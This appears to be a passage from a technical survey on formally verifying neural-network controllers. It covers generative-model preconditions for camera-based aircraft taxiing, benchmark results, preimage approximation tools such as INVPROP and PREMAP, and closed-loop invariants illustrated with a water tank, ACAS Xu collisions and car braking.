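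False alarms cause a different problem. The verifier still searches all possible pixel values, and g will output "yes" for some images that contain only noise. If f does not slow down for one of them, the verifier returns it as a counterexample. Xie and colleagues allow several specification networks in one property, so an engineer could add one that accepts only images resembling the real data. But that network can also make mistakes, and if it rejects an unusual photograph, the guarantee no longer covers that photograph.

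### Generating the image from the physical state

A helper model can also work in the opposite direction and produce images from a physical description. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a taxiing aircraft. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) In the simulation, a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B films a runway at Grant County International Airport. A network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

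The original images in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) are in colour and measure 200 by 360 pixels, so each contains 216,000 numbers. The controller receives a grey version of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers, which the researchers shift so that they always average 0.5. This average is one of the few facts about the images that an engineer could write as a linear relation, but it excludes hardly any of the noise patterns.

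Katz and colleagues trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). Its generator G produces an image from the state (p, θ) and two latent variables z₁ and z₂, which are random numbers between −1 and 1. Its discriminator learns to distinguish these images from the training images. The latent variables represent variation in the image that p and θ don't determine, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible at that point on the runway. The training data were 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.

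The generator produces exactly the kind of image that the controller f receives, so the researchers connected the two:

F(p, θ, z₁, z₂) = f(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂)).

This combined network has four inputs, and the precondition is again a box. If a positive p means the centreline is on the left, "about 2 metres to the left" becomes 1.9 ≤ p ≤ 2.1, with −1 ≤ z₁, z₂ ≤ 1 and a range for θ. The postcondition can also refer to the true position, which a recogniser that outputs only yes or no does not provide. For example, it can require the estimate of p to be wrong by at most 0.5 metres.

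Most verifiers cannot easily handle the type of generator that produces the best images, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it. They also tried training a small generator directly against the discriminator, but it showed signs of mode collapse, in which a generator produces nearly the same image for many different inputs. A collapsed generator gives the controller fewer images to handle, which can make a proof easier but also less useful.

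Using the imitating network, the researchers proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and brings it close to the centreline within a few seconds, for every image the generator can produce. An earlier approach searched for noise that would steer the aircraft off the runway, but it gave no guarantee and did not cover changes such as different lighting or skid marks.

If the engineers know the camera and the scene precisely, they can calculate the image instead of learning to draw it. Take a camera 2 metres above the ground that looks straight along the runway and has a focal length of 400 pixels. A point on the ground X metres to the left and Z metres ahead then appears

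400·X / Z pixels left of the image's centre and 400·2 / Z pixels below the horizon.

A point on the centreline 2 metres to the left and 20 metres ahead appears 40 pixels left of centre and 40 pixels below the horizon. If the aircraft moves a metre further from the line, the point shifts to 60 pixels left of centre. A program can calculate the edges of the painted stripe in the same way to determine which pixels are white for a given position. Dividing by the distance ahead, Z, is nonlinear, so a verifier needs bounds around the resulting curves.

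*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses such a geometric model of a perspective camera to verify properties of a trained network that guides an aircraft as it approaches a runway. The model relates the aircraft's position to the network's input. An engineer can check the assumptions of a geometric model by measuring the lens and the runway, whereas the assumptions of a trained generator are hidden in its weights. But a geometric model omits haze, wet asphalt and shadows unless somebody adds them. Katz and colleagues criticize earlier methods of this kind because an exact geometric mapping often does not exist in complicated real scenes.

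### Two benchmarks with four and five inputs

Dividing the region into small boxes remains practical when there are few inputs. Cutting each of four ranges into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes, while doing the same with 128 pixels would give 10¹²⁸. Ladner and colleagues report results from the 2026 competition for two benchmarks with few enough inputs to divide this way. LinearizeNN uses the combined taxiing network of Katz and colleagues. The other, cGAN, has five inputs: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four latent variables. Its generator produces the view from the car behind as an image of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels.

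Two other benchmarks in the table are useful for comparison. "Dist shift" combines a classifier for handwritten digits with a generator that slants a given digit. MetaRoom uses detailed 3D scans of rooms to calculate what a camera sees as it moves. The tools α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck obtained the same counts on each of the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs of the verified network | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples |
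|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| cGAN | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Dist shift | 792, of which 784 hold the given digit | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |

LinearizeNN is no longer difficult. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, although one of them was SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers are not proofs. A proof of the benchmark's property, the linear bound described earlier, shows only that the linear formula approximates the network well in a small region, not that the network estimates the aircraft's position correctly. The benchmark also restricts the two latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, although Katz and colleagues trained the generator on values from −1 to 1. The proofs therefore leave out 36% of the latent combinations (1 − 0.8²).

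The cGAN benchmark is harder despite having only one more input, because its networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters and some are vision transformers, a more complicated architecture. PyRAT proved as many instances as the two leading tools, and NeuralSAT proved four. NNV and CORA found counterexamples but did not prove any instances.

The counterexamples in cGAN also give a reason to doubt generators. The verified network consists of the generator followed by its discriminator, which estimates the distance to the vehicle from the generated image. The property requires this estimate to stay within a slightly wider range around the distance given to the generator, and it fails in at least 12 of the 21 instances. Either the generator draws the vehicle at the wrong distance or the discriminator misjudges a correct image, and the result does not show which. If the taxiing generator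 also drew images for the wrong position, a proof for "2 metres to the left" would apply to images for some other position. However, the ranges were chosen for the benchmark, so 12 out of 21 is not an error rate for generators in general.

MetaRoom turns a camera's physical movement back into pixel limits. The camera moves in only one way at a time, so a single number could describe each image. But the benchmark gives the verifier the lowest and highest value that each of the 5,376 inputs takes during the movement. These limits form a box that, like other boxes, loses the relation between the inputs and admits images that no camera position produces. That may be why the movements are so small. One is 10 micrometres, about a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper.

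### Images that the helper model leaves out

Strictly speaking, the taxiing proof covers almost no real photographs. The generator has four inputs, so its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, and such a surface has no volume. A real camera adds a little noise to every pixel, so its images will almost never lie exactly on that surface.

Katz and colleagues recognise this and measure how close the generator comes to the training images. For each training image, they compute the distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) to the nearest image the generator can produce. To find that image, they use a verifier that can also minimise a function over a region, so the search covers all the generator's inputs rather than a sample. The distribution of these distances can be used to compare generators.

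To work out how wrong the controller might be, an engineer needs both the distance and a bound on how quickly the output changes, as with the bearing windows. If the position estimate can change by at most 4 metres per unit of distance, a photograph 0.5 from the nearest generated image may give an estimate up to 2 metres different from that image's, which could be too much for a runway. The engineer could instead let the verifier add a small error to every pixel of every generated image, which would give the covered region a volume, but the verifier would then have 132 inputs instead of four.

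The measurement also depends on which images the researchers use. Katz and colleagues assume that their training images represent everything the controller will encounter. Those images come from a simulator and show 200 metres of one runway, so even if the distance were zero for all of them, the researchers could conclude nothing about fog, a dirty lens or another airport. Testing the generator on real photographs left out of its training would be more informative.

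Ryan and McDermid doubt that descriptions written by people are the right starting point. Their 2024 SAFECOMP position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, compares learned models with conventional components. Engineers can build a conventional component for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. The human operator also understands the conditions in much the same way as the designers. A learned model does not, because its domain consists of arrays of numbers. Two scenes that match the same description may be very different as arrays, and conditions that are hard for people, such as fog or rain, are not necessarily the ones that cause a network to fail.

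Ryan and McDermid show street art on a building that an object detector labelled as a bus. They also cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software kept reclassifying her, and each time it lost the information about her path. A person crossing a road with a bicycle would fit most people's description of normal traffic. Ryan and McDermid argue that a more detailed description or more training data would close a few gaps at best, and could give engineers false confidence.

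This objection applies to all the helper models to some degree. People choose a recogniser's labels, and they chose p and θ as the named inputs of the taxiing generator. The two latent variables are meant to capture the other variation in the images, but nothing ensures that they include the differences the controller is most sensitive to. Still, two examples do not show how often a human description and a network's behaviour diverge, and the taxiing proof at least covers every combination of the generator's inputs rather than a sample.

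Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained network to find the region where it works, and then translating the result into terms a safety engineer can use. They would retrain the network only if a gap in that region is dangerous and the rest of the system cannot compensate for it. They are unsure how feasible this is. Translating from numbers back to the real world is difficult, and the region may change each time engineers retrain the network.

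## Can the condition be computed from the model or from data?

Engineers usually write a precondition and then check it with a verifier. Ryan and McDermid propose fixing the postcondition Q first and having a program search for the inputs on which the network satisfies it. Some programs compute these inputs from the network's weights and can prove the result. Others run the model on many examples and fit a condition that separates good outcomes from bad ones.

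### The exact answer for the tank

The idea comes from ordinary program verification. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) defines the weakest precondition of a program as the most general condition that, if true before the program runs, guarantees the postcondition afterwards. For programs with loops, no algorithm can calculate it in every case. A feed-forward network has no loops, so the calculation is always possible in principle. The result is the preimage of the permitted outputs, restricted to the box C of inputs under consideration:

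{x ∈ C : f(x) satisfies Q}.

For the tank's network, f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 8), and Q is f ≤ 3. The two ReLUs give four cases:

- If both output zero, then f = 0 and Q holds.
- If only the second is active, Q requires x₂ − 8 ≤ 3, which is true of every reading up to 10.
- If only the first is active, Q requires 2(x₂ − x₁) ≤ 3.
- If both are active, Q requires 2(x₂ − x₁) + (x₂ − 8) ≤ 3.

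Together, the four cases reduce to two inequalities, x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1.5 and 3x₂ − 2x₁ ≤ 11. Both hold on the 62.875% of the square mentioned at the start.

Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Practical tools therefore approximate the preimage.

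### Approximating the preimage from inside and outside

An under-approximation lies entirely inside the preimage of the permitted outputs. All its inputs produce permitted outputs, so it is a sound precondition, although it may be stricter than necessary. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage and possibly some inputs that fail, so an engineer cannot use it as a precondition, but every input outside it fails. An engineer can also over-approximate the preimage of the forbidden outputs, in which case every input outside the resulting set is safe.

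Linear relaxation produces both kinds of approximation by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l) for any α from 0 to 1.

In the tank, x₂ − x₁ lies between −10 and 10, and x₂ − 8 lies between −8 and 2. The upper lines for the two ReLUs are therefore (x₂ − x₁ + 10)/2 and 0.2x₂, which gives

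f ≤ 1.2x₂ − x₁ + 10.

Wherever the right-hand side is at most 3, f is also at most 3. This proves the postcondition for x₁ ≥ 1.2x₂ + 7, a triangle that covers 3.75% of the square. This precondition is valid, but the real tank never satisfies it because it requires the level to fall by at least 7 metres between readings.

The outer bound uses α = 1 for the first ReLU and α = 0 for the second. This gives f ≥ 2(x₂ − x₁), so every permitted input satisfies x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1.5. The 36.125% of the square outside this set certainly fails, and the 60.125% between the two bounds remains undecided.

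Splitting the square along the line x₂ = x₁ makes the under-approximation much larger. In the half where the level does not rise, the first term of f is zero, so f ≤ 0.2x₂ ≤ 2, which proves f ≤ 3 throughout that half. In the other half, the first ReLU equals x₂ − x₁, so f ≤ 2(x₂ − x₁) + 0.2x₂, which proves f ≤ 3 for every pair with 2.2x₂ − 2x₁ ≤ 3. The under-approximation now covers about 59.0% of the square, including every pair in which the level rises by at most 0.5 metres, so one split is enough to cover the tank's operating region. A second split, at x₂ = 8, would give the exact preimage.

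### INVPROP: enclosing the failures

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, presented an algorithm called INVPROP that encloses a preimage between flat boundaries. For each of several chosen directions c, it computes a lower bound on

c·x over all x in C for which f(x) lies in the chosen output set.

Each bound excludes everything on one side of a line (or, with more inputs, a hyperplane). The intersection of the remaining half-spaces provably contains the preimage.

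Ordinary bound propagation computes bounds on each layer in turn from the input range. Here the input range is the whole domain, so those bounds are very loose. INVPROP also uses the output condition, and it repeats the calculation because tighter bounds on one layer can tighten the bounds on the layers before and after it.

The tank example shows why the repetition matters. For the output set f ≥ 3, the relaxation above first gives a lower bound of −7.5 on x₂ − x₁, which excludes hardly any plausible pair. Replacing −10 with −7.5 as the lower limit of the first ReLU's input tightens that ReLU's upper line. After about ten rounds the lower limit is positive, the relaxation of that ReLU is exact, and the bound reaches 0.5. Every failure therefore has a rise of at least 0.5 metres. The calculation uses no information about the pipes, but an engineer can compare this limit with the inlet's capacity.

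Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a double integrator, a standard control problem with two state variables. They combined the controller and the equations of motion into one network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons, then chained copies of it to look up to ten time steps back from an obstacle. Using 40 directions, their enclosing set was 1.46 times as large as the true one, compared with 4,021 times for ReBreach-LP, the best earlier method. The computation took 18 seconds instead of 43. For a quadrotor with six state variables, they report bounds 257 times tighter than before.

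They estimated the size of the true set for the double integrator from a million samples, so the ratios are approximate. The enclosure is proven, subject to the rounding errors described earlier. But the networks have only a handful of neurons, and the gain is partly because the earlier bounds had become loose after ten steps.

### PREMAP: filling in the safe part

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aims to approximate the preimage tightly from inside or outside. The program computes linear bounds for the whole input box, then repeatedly splits the piece with the largest gap between the approximation and the estimated preimage, computing new bounds on the resulting pieces until the approximation is good enough. The result is a union of polytopes, which are regions bounded by linear inequalities, and the user can stop at any time with a valid answer. Random samples guide the splitting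 and provide the coverage figures, but the claim that every point in an under-approximating polytope satisfies Q depends on the linear bounds.

The researchers compared PREMAP with an exact method on two tasks. The first uses a network with two layers of 10 ReLUs that assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking lots. The second uses nine networks from the collision avoidance system VerticalCAS, and the goal is to find the encounters in which they issue a particular advisory. The table gives averages for under-approximations.

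| Task | Method | Polytopes | Seconds | Share of the exact preimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Exact | 13 | 3,175 | 100% |
| Parking | PREMAP | 4 | 1.1 | 94.5% |
| VerticalCAS | Exact | 131 | 6,363 | 100% |
| VerticalCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 10.8 | 90.8% |

An engineer learns more from a set of inputs for which the specification holds than from a failed proof. On one task for a controller that balances a pole on a cart, α,β-CROWN reported that the specification was false. PREMAP returned two polytopes in which the specification holds, and together they cover an estimated 94.9% of the preimage.

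Larger problems need many more polytopes. For a controller with two layers of 256 neurons, PREMAP needed 211 polytopes to cover 75% of the preimage. Tripling the range of one input raised the number to 677, which took almost ten minutes to compute. The larger set is still a sound precondition that a computer can check quickly, but a person could not recognise a physical limit by reading it. On images of handwritten digits, the method failed when just 16 pixels in the centre could vary freely, producing 678 polytopes that covered only 43% of the preimage.

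*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) improves the program with tighter bounds and a better choice of which neuron to split. It reports speed-ups of at least tenfold on control tasks, and the improved program can handle convolutional networks. In tests where a small patch of pixels could vary freely, three times as many non-trivial cases finished within the time limit.

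Their version also accepts a weight for each input. This matters for a physical system because a box's share of the volume is a poor estimate of its share of real inputs. The tank's operating region takes up 9.75% of the square. An under-approximation could cover 90% of the exact preimage and still miss 6.3% of the square, an area almost two thirds the size of the operating region. An engineer could set the weight to zero outside the operating region, so that the program measures coverage only inside that region. If the weight is concentrated in a very small region, however, the program needs many more samples for a reliable estimate.

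### Guessing boxes and then checking them

Liu, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer a union of boxes because people can read it. Their tool, PreBoxes, first adds layers to the network that combine the whole postcondition into a single output, which is positive exactly when the postcondition holds. It then works in a loop:

1. Divide the input domain into boxes.
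2. Sample points on the boundary of each box. If any of them violates the postcondition, set the box aside.
3. Merge neighbouring boxes that passed, so that fewer proofs are necessary.
4. Ask a verifier to prove the postcondition on each merged box.
5. Divide the rejected and undecided boxes further and repeat.

Samples alone cannot prove that a box is safe, since its interior can contain failures even if its whole boundary is safe. The box becomes a proved precondition only when the verifier confirms it. Because the search treats the network as a black box, PreBoxes can handle any kind of network that the verifier supports.

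Boxes approximate the tank's operating region poorly. If we cut the square into 100 boxes with sides of 1 metre, 54 of them satisfy f ≤ 3 everywhere. These merge into nine long boxes, one for each metre of the second reading from 0 to 9. They cover 54% of the square but omit 19% of the area that the tank can use. They exclude ordinary rises, such as one from 4.9 to 5.1 metres, because the box containing that rise also contains a rise from 4 to 6 metres. Smaller boxes would omit less of the usable area, but still some of it.

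Liu and colleagues evaluated PreBoxes on more than 20 models and 23 properties, including ACAS Xu with all its inputs free to vary. They report that it generally found weaker preconditions than three existing methods, so its guarantees covered more inputs.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to verify a network under a fixed precondition, but it does not compute the precondition. It studies the tree of subproblems that a verifier creates by splitting ReLUs. Along each path, there is usually a depth, called the verdict boundary, at which the subproblems become easy enough to prove. Existing verifiers reach it one split at a time, while the new method makes several splits at once and then searches between the last failure and the first success. On 500 image classification problems, this reduced the average verification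 time by 17 to 30%. A tool like PreBoxes, which calls a verifier repeatedly, could benefit from the faster answers.

### Patterns of active neurons

A precondition can also refer to the network's interior. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that looks for rules of the form

for all x: σ(F_l(x)) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

where F_l(x) contains the neuron values in layer l and σ says which of those neurons are active and which are not. Such a pattern corresponds to a union of convex regions in the input space, so a short rule about a few neurons can describe a complicated set of inputs.

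In the tank example, the rule "if the first ReLU is inactive, then f ≤ 3" is true, and the split above proved it by settling one half of the square. The rule covers that half, which contains no pair in which the level rises. To cover rising levels, an engineer would have to add a limit on the inputs.

A pattern that a program extracts from examples is a conjecture until a verifier proves it for every input. Geng and colleagues used a verifier to prove their activation conditions on digit images.

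### Working backwards with approximate rules

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) uses the language of weakest preconditions, but its method gives no proof. Its tool, DeepInfer, starts with a condition on the output and works backward to the data, applying a rule at each layer to obtain a condition on that layer's input. A layer usually has different numbers of inputs and outputs, so it has no ordinary inverse, and DeepInfer uses a least-squares solution instead.

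Bounding each input separately can admit inputs that violate the postcondition. In a simplified example, a single step computes y = x₁ − x₂ and has the postcondition y ≤ 2. Its weakest precondition is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2. The smallest least-squares solution of y = 2 is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Applying the same inequality to each input gives x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ −1. But x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −5 satisfy both bounds and give y = 6.

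DeepInfer then adjusts its conditions to data. It counts how often the inputs in a validation set violate the conditions, takes the mean as a threshold, and uses a decision tree to judge whether the model's prediction for a new input is correct, incorrect or uncertain. One of the models predicts diabetes from eight measurements and is right 77% of the time, and DeepInfer aims to identify the patients for whom it is wrong.

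Across 29 models and four datasets, violations of the inferred conditions correlated strongly with wrong predictions (0.88, where 1 is perfect). For the more accurate models, Ahmed and colleagues report that DeepInfer had a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for an earlier tool, SelfChecker. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a tool finds, and F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the tool's findings that are right. These results make DeepInfer useful as a warning system, and it takes only 0.22 seconds to check a whole test set. However, the results are averages over particular datasets, and a patient who satisfies every condition can still receive a wrong prediction.

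### Learning a formula from simulated signals

When the input is a signal over time, a program can learn a condition in signal temporal logic, the notation introduced earlier for "always" and "within three readings". The method in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) needs only a simulation of the component, whether or not it contains a neural network.

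1. Generate random input signals, run the simulation and label each signal good or bad according to the output.
2. Try formulas with open parameters, from short to long. For each formula, compute how strongly every signal satisfies or violates it at several parameter settings, and train a decision tree on these numbers to separate good signals from bad.
3. If the tree is accurate enough, convert it into a single formula.
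4. Run an optimiser that searches for a signal that satisfies the formula but produces a bad output. If it finds one, add the signal to the bad examples and continue from step 2.

The preference for short formulas makes the result readable. For a simulated automatic transmission, the researchers required engine speed to stay at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute and vehicle speed at or below 120 miles per hour. From 300 training signals, their program learned in 28 seconds that the throttle must stay below 40.4 between times 240 and 480. The formula correctly classified 98% of another 300 signals.

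The formula therefore misclassified about six signals. If any of them satisfied the formula but broke a speed limit, the formula is not a precondition in the strict sense, however accurate it is. It also does not limit the throttle before time 240, so it permits full throttle early in the drive. Nobody has proved that the engine stays within its limit on every such drive, although the optimiser in step 4 makes a serious mistake less likely.

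A test with a known answer produced the opposite error, a formula stricter than it needed to be. The test used an oscillator that gives an excessive output if one input falls below zero and a second input does the same within 3 seconds. The learned formula ruled out the second fall for 5 seconds. It was 100% accurate on both training and test signals, because the training set contained no case in which the second fall came between 3 and 5 seconds after the first. This error does not compromise safety, but a gap in the samples can also make a formula too permissive, and a test set with the same gap would not reveal the error.

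### Comparing the computed set with the physical one

An engineer who already knows the operating region can check whether the network is safe there with an ordinary verifier query, which tests whether every input in the region has an output that satisfies Q. This is equivalent to testing whether the region lies inside the preimage of Q, so the engineer does not need to compute the preimage. If the verifier proves the property, the guarantee covers all intended use. If the proof fails, computing the preimage is worth the effort because it shows which part of the region the guarantee still covers. The preimage is also useful when the region is not yet final, since a manufacturer can compute it once and compare it with several tank designs.

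Both sets must use the same inputs and units, which is easy for two water levels but not for photographs. Even then, an input outside an under-approximation does not necessarily fail, because it may lie in the undecided part, as most of the tank's square did before the first split. The engineer should refine the approximation there, or look for an actual failure, before changing the machine.

In the tank with the larger inlet pipe, the level can change by 0.6 metres between readings, so the operating region is a slightly wider band. The exact preimage omits a small triangle of this band, with corners at (9.2, 9.8), (9.4, 10) and (9.5, 10). The triangle makes up less than 0.1% of the band, and its second reading is always above 9.8 metres. A single counterexample such as (9.4, 10) would not have shown how small the triangle is or that it contains only high levels.

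The engineer could retrain the network with additional examples from the triangle. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* includes a similar step in training. It treats the states where a network's safety condition fails as a preimage, and uses an approximate enumeration of them to guide further training. But retraining changes the function everywhere, so the engineer has to compute or verify the whole region again.

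Restricting the operation leaves the network unchanged. With an overflow pipe at 9.8 metres, f can reach at most 2 × 0.6 + 1.8 = 3, so the original claim holds for the entire new region. The pipe reduces storage by 0.2 metres.

If the tank needs that storage, a simpler controller can take over whenever the level exceeds 9.8 metres. Liu and colleagues suggest using computed preconditions this way, with a monitor that rejects inputs outside the boxes and an arrangement called the Simplex architecture that hands over control. The tank's monitor only has to compare the level with 9.8 metres. If the gauge can read too low, the switch must happen at a lower reading. The simpler controller also needs its own proof for the levels it takes over.

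## Does a controlled system stay inside the region?

A proof about one pump command does not by itself cover the next one. Each command changes the water level, which produces the network's next reading. In this closed loop, the network's outputs partly determine its later inputs, so a poor command can move the machine to a state that the precondition does not cover.

Suppose the owner wants the tank never to overflow. To keep the arithmetic short, let the network take a single reading h and output g(h), the number of metres by which the pump lowers the level before the next reading. Inflow raises the level by an unknown amount d, between 0 and 0.5 metres, in the same 10 seconds:

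next level = h + d − g(h).

With g(h) = 0.2·ReLU(h − 8), the tank can overflow even though a verifier can easily prove that the pump runs whenever the level is above 8 metres and never runs more slowly at a higher level. If the inlet stays fully open, a level of 9 metres is followed by 9.3, 9.54, 9.73, 9.89 and 10.01, so the tank overflows in 50 seconds.

### From one step to every step

An invariant is a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once it is inside. If P is the set, f the controller and w the disturbance (here, the inflow), an engineer has to prove three things:

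1. The starting state satisfies P.
2. If a state x satisfies P, the next state also satisfies P, for every disturbance w within its limits.
3. Every state that satisfies P is safe.

P holds at the start and each step preserves it, so by induction it holds after every step.

A stronger pump shows how this works. With g(h) = 0.5·ReLU(h − 8), let P be 0 ≤ h ≤ 9. If the level is at most 8 metres, the pump is off and the next level is at most 8.5. If it is between 8 and 9, the next level is

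h + d − 0.5(h − 8) = 0.5h + 4 + d,

which lies between 8 and 9. The level therefore never exceeds 9 metres, however the inflow varies within its limits.

A set of safe states need not be an invariant. All levels up to 8.5 metres are safe, but 8.5 can lead to 8.75, so a proof with the precondition h ≤ 8.5 may cover the first decision but not the second. Sensor errors change the invariant. If the gauge can read 0.1 metres too low, the pump may remove 0.05 metres less than it should, and a level of 9 can lead to 9.05. The range up to 9.1 metres is then an invariant. In general, the upper limit is 8 + 2d + e, where d is the largest rise and e is the largest error.

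The second of the three claims involves both the network and the tank, but we can rewrite it for the network alone. With an exact gauge, the next level stays between 0 and 9 metres for every permitted inflow if

0 ≤ h ≤ 9 ⇒ h − 8.5 ≤ g(h) ≤ h.

This is an ordinary specification for a verifier. Any network that meets it prevents overflow, including one that runs the pump more gently at night to save electricity.

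### Limited time, unlimited time and the plant model

The weak pump would pass any check that looks only four readings ahead. Many closed-loop tools also check only a limited time. They start with a set of states, compute the set that the system can reach after one step, and repeat this up to a fixed horizon. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon rarely exceeds a few hundred steps. That may be enough for a landing, which ends. But a cruise control must be safe however long the trip is, as *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) points out.

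Extending the horizon is difficult because the computed set often grows faster than the real one. For the stronger pump, the interval method described earlier tracks the level (0 to 9 metres) and the amount removed (0 to 0.5 metres) as separate ranges, without the relation between them. Its upper bound therefore rises to 9.5, then 10, then 10.5 metres, and after three steps it can't rule out an overflow, even though none ever happens. An invariant avoids this growth because the proof needs only one step.

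Even a guarantee for unlimited time holds only for the plant model, the equations that describe the physical system. Suppose somebody fits the larger inlet pipe, so that the level can rise by 0.6 metres between readings. The drain can lower it by at most 0.5 metres in that time, so the real level can rise by 0.1 metres per reading while the pump runs at full capacity, until the tank overflows. The formula above still gives a safe-looking limit of 9.2 metres, because it ignores the drain's capacity. The induction is correct for the equations, but they no longer describe the tank. The omission did no harm with the smaller inlet, because control never required faster draining.

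### Collisions that the ACAS Xu properties did not exclude

The ten ACAS Xu properties described earlier concern single decisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the networks prevent collisions. They chose assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are exact, and the aircraft receiving advisories keeps its speed constant and follows each new one immediately with a perfect turn. A collision would therefore be hard to blame on difficult conditions, although avoiding collisions under these assumptions would not establish safety in real traffic.

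Their method works backward from the collision:

1. Divide the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation, into small cells.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, compute where the two aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the states in which they would really have issued that advisory.
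4. Repeat from the states that remain. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision. If every branch of the search runs out of earlier states, the system is safe.

A cell contains infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran round each state to a grid before the network receives it. One run of the network then gives its output for all the states that round to the same values. The resulting proof applies to the system with rounded inputs, not the original one. When the proof failed, they refined the grid until they found paths that also ended in a collision when the original networks ran without rounding.

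They could prove the rounded system safe when they narrowed the range of speeds for one's own aircraft. An engineer could build the rounding into the aircraft's software, so the proof is potentially a usable guarantee for a smaller operating region. But they checked for collisions only once per second, which weakens the proof of safety, though not the counterexamples. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second, the highest speed in the permitted range, cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds and could pass through it between checks. They note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

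The ten input-output properties did not exclude these collisions because none of them refers to the aircraft's later positions, which one run of the network does not compute. Property 3, for example, requires a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In an invented case that is not from Bak and Tran, a network could satisfy this property by advising a left turn in one second and a right turn in the next, while the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. A turn can also begin too late or end too soon. The perfect scores on ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition therefore do not contradict Bak and Tran's result.

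The counterexamples do not give a collision rate. They also concern networks that compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so they do not show that later versions have the same fault.

### A control envelope becomes the network's specification

The condition h − 8.5 ≤ g(h) ≤ h is a simple control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state but not which one to take. Control engineers have proved envelopes safe for many machines. Teuber and colleagues' VerSAILLE method reuses those proofs for neural networks.

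Their running example is a car that approaches another car travelling at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the closing speed and B the strongest braking. Full braking reduces the closing speed to zero within v²/(2B) metres, so the car can still avoid a crash as long as

p > v² / (2B).

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 10 metres. Suppose the controller decides once per second. If it coasts, the gap shrinks by 10 metres before it can react, so it may coast only if the gap exceeds 20 metres. At 15 metres it must brake. Either way, the gap still exceeds the braking distance one second later, so the inequality is an invariant.

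*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives a simplified version in which the network must brake fully whenever the inequality holds. This condition is safe and easy to state, but a car that obeyed it would fall further and further behind, so a useful envelope leaves the network a choice. The paper also divides the argument into three lemmas. The first concerns the network and its normalised numbers, the second translates the result into physical units, and the third derives from it that the car is safe.

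VerSAILLE proceeds as follows:

1. Someone proves in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, that every controller inside the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof supplies an invariant.
2. A program called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted actions.
3. A verifier tries to prove that whenever the state satisfies the invariant, the network's action satisfies the formula.

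If the verifier succeeds, a theorem by Teuber and colleagues extends the envelope's safety guarantee to the system that includes the network. The invariant is the precondition and the envelope is the postcondition, so an ordinary proof about one decision is enough.

Most verifiers don't accept these formulas, which contain products, squares, and many combinations of "and" and "or". A second algorithm, Mosaic, encloses the curves between linear pieces and splits the formula into queries for an existing verifier. It then checks each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. For aircraft collision avoidance, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, whereas a naive split could have produced up to 39 trillion.

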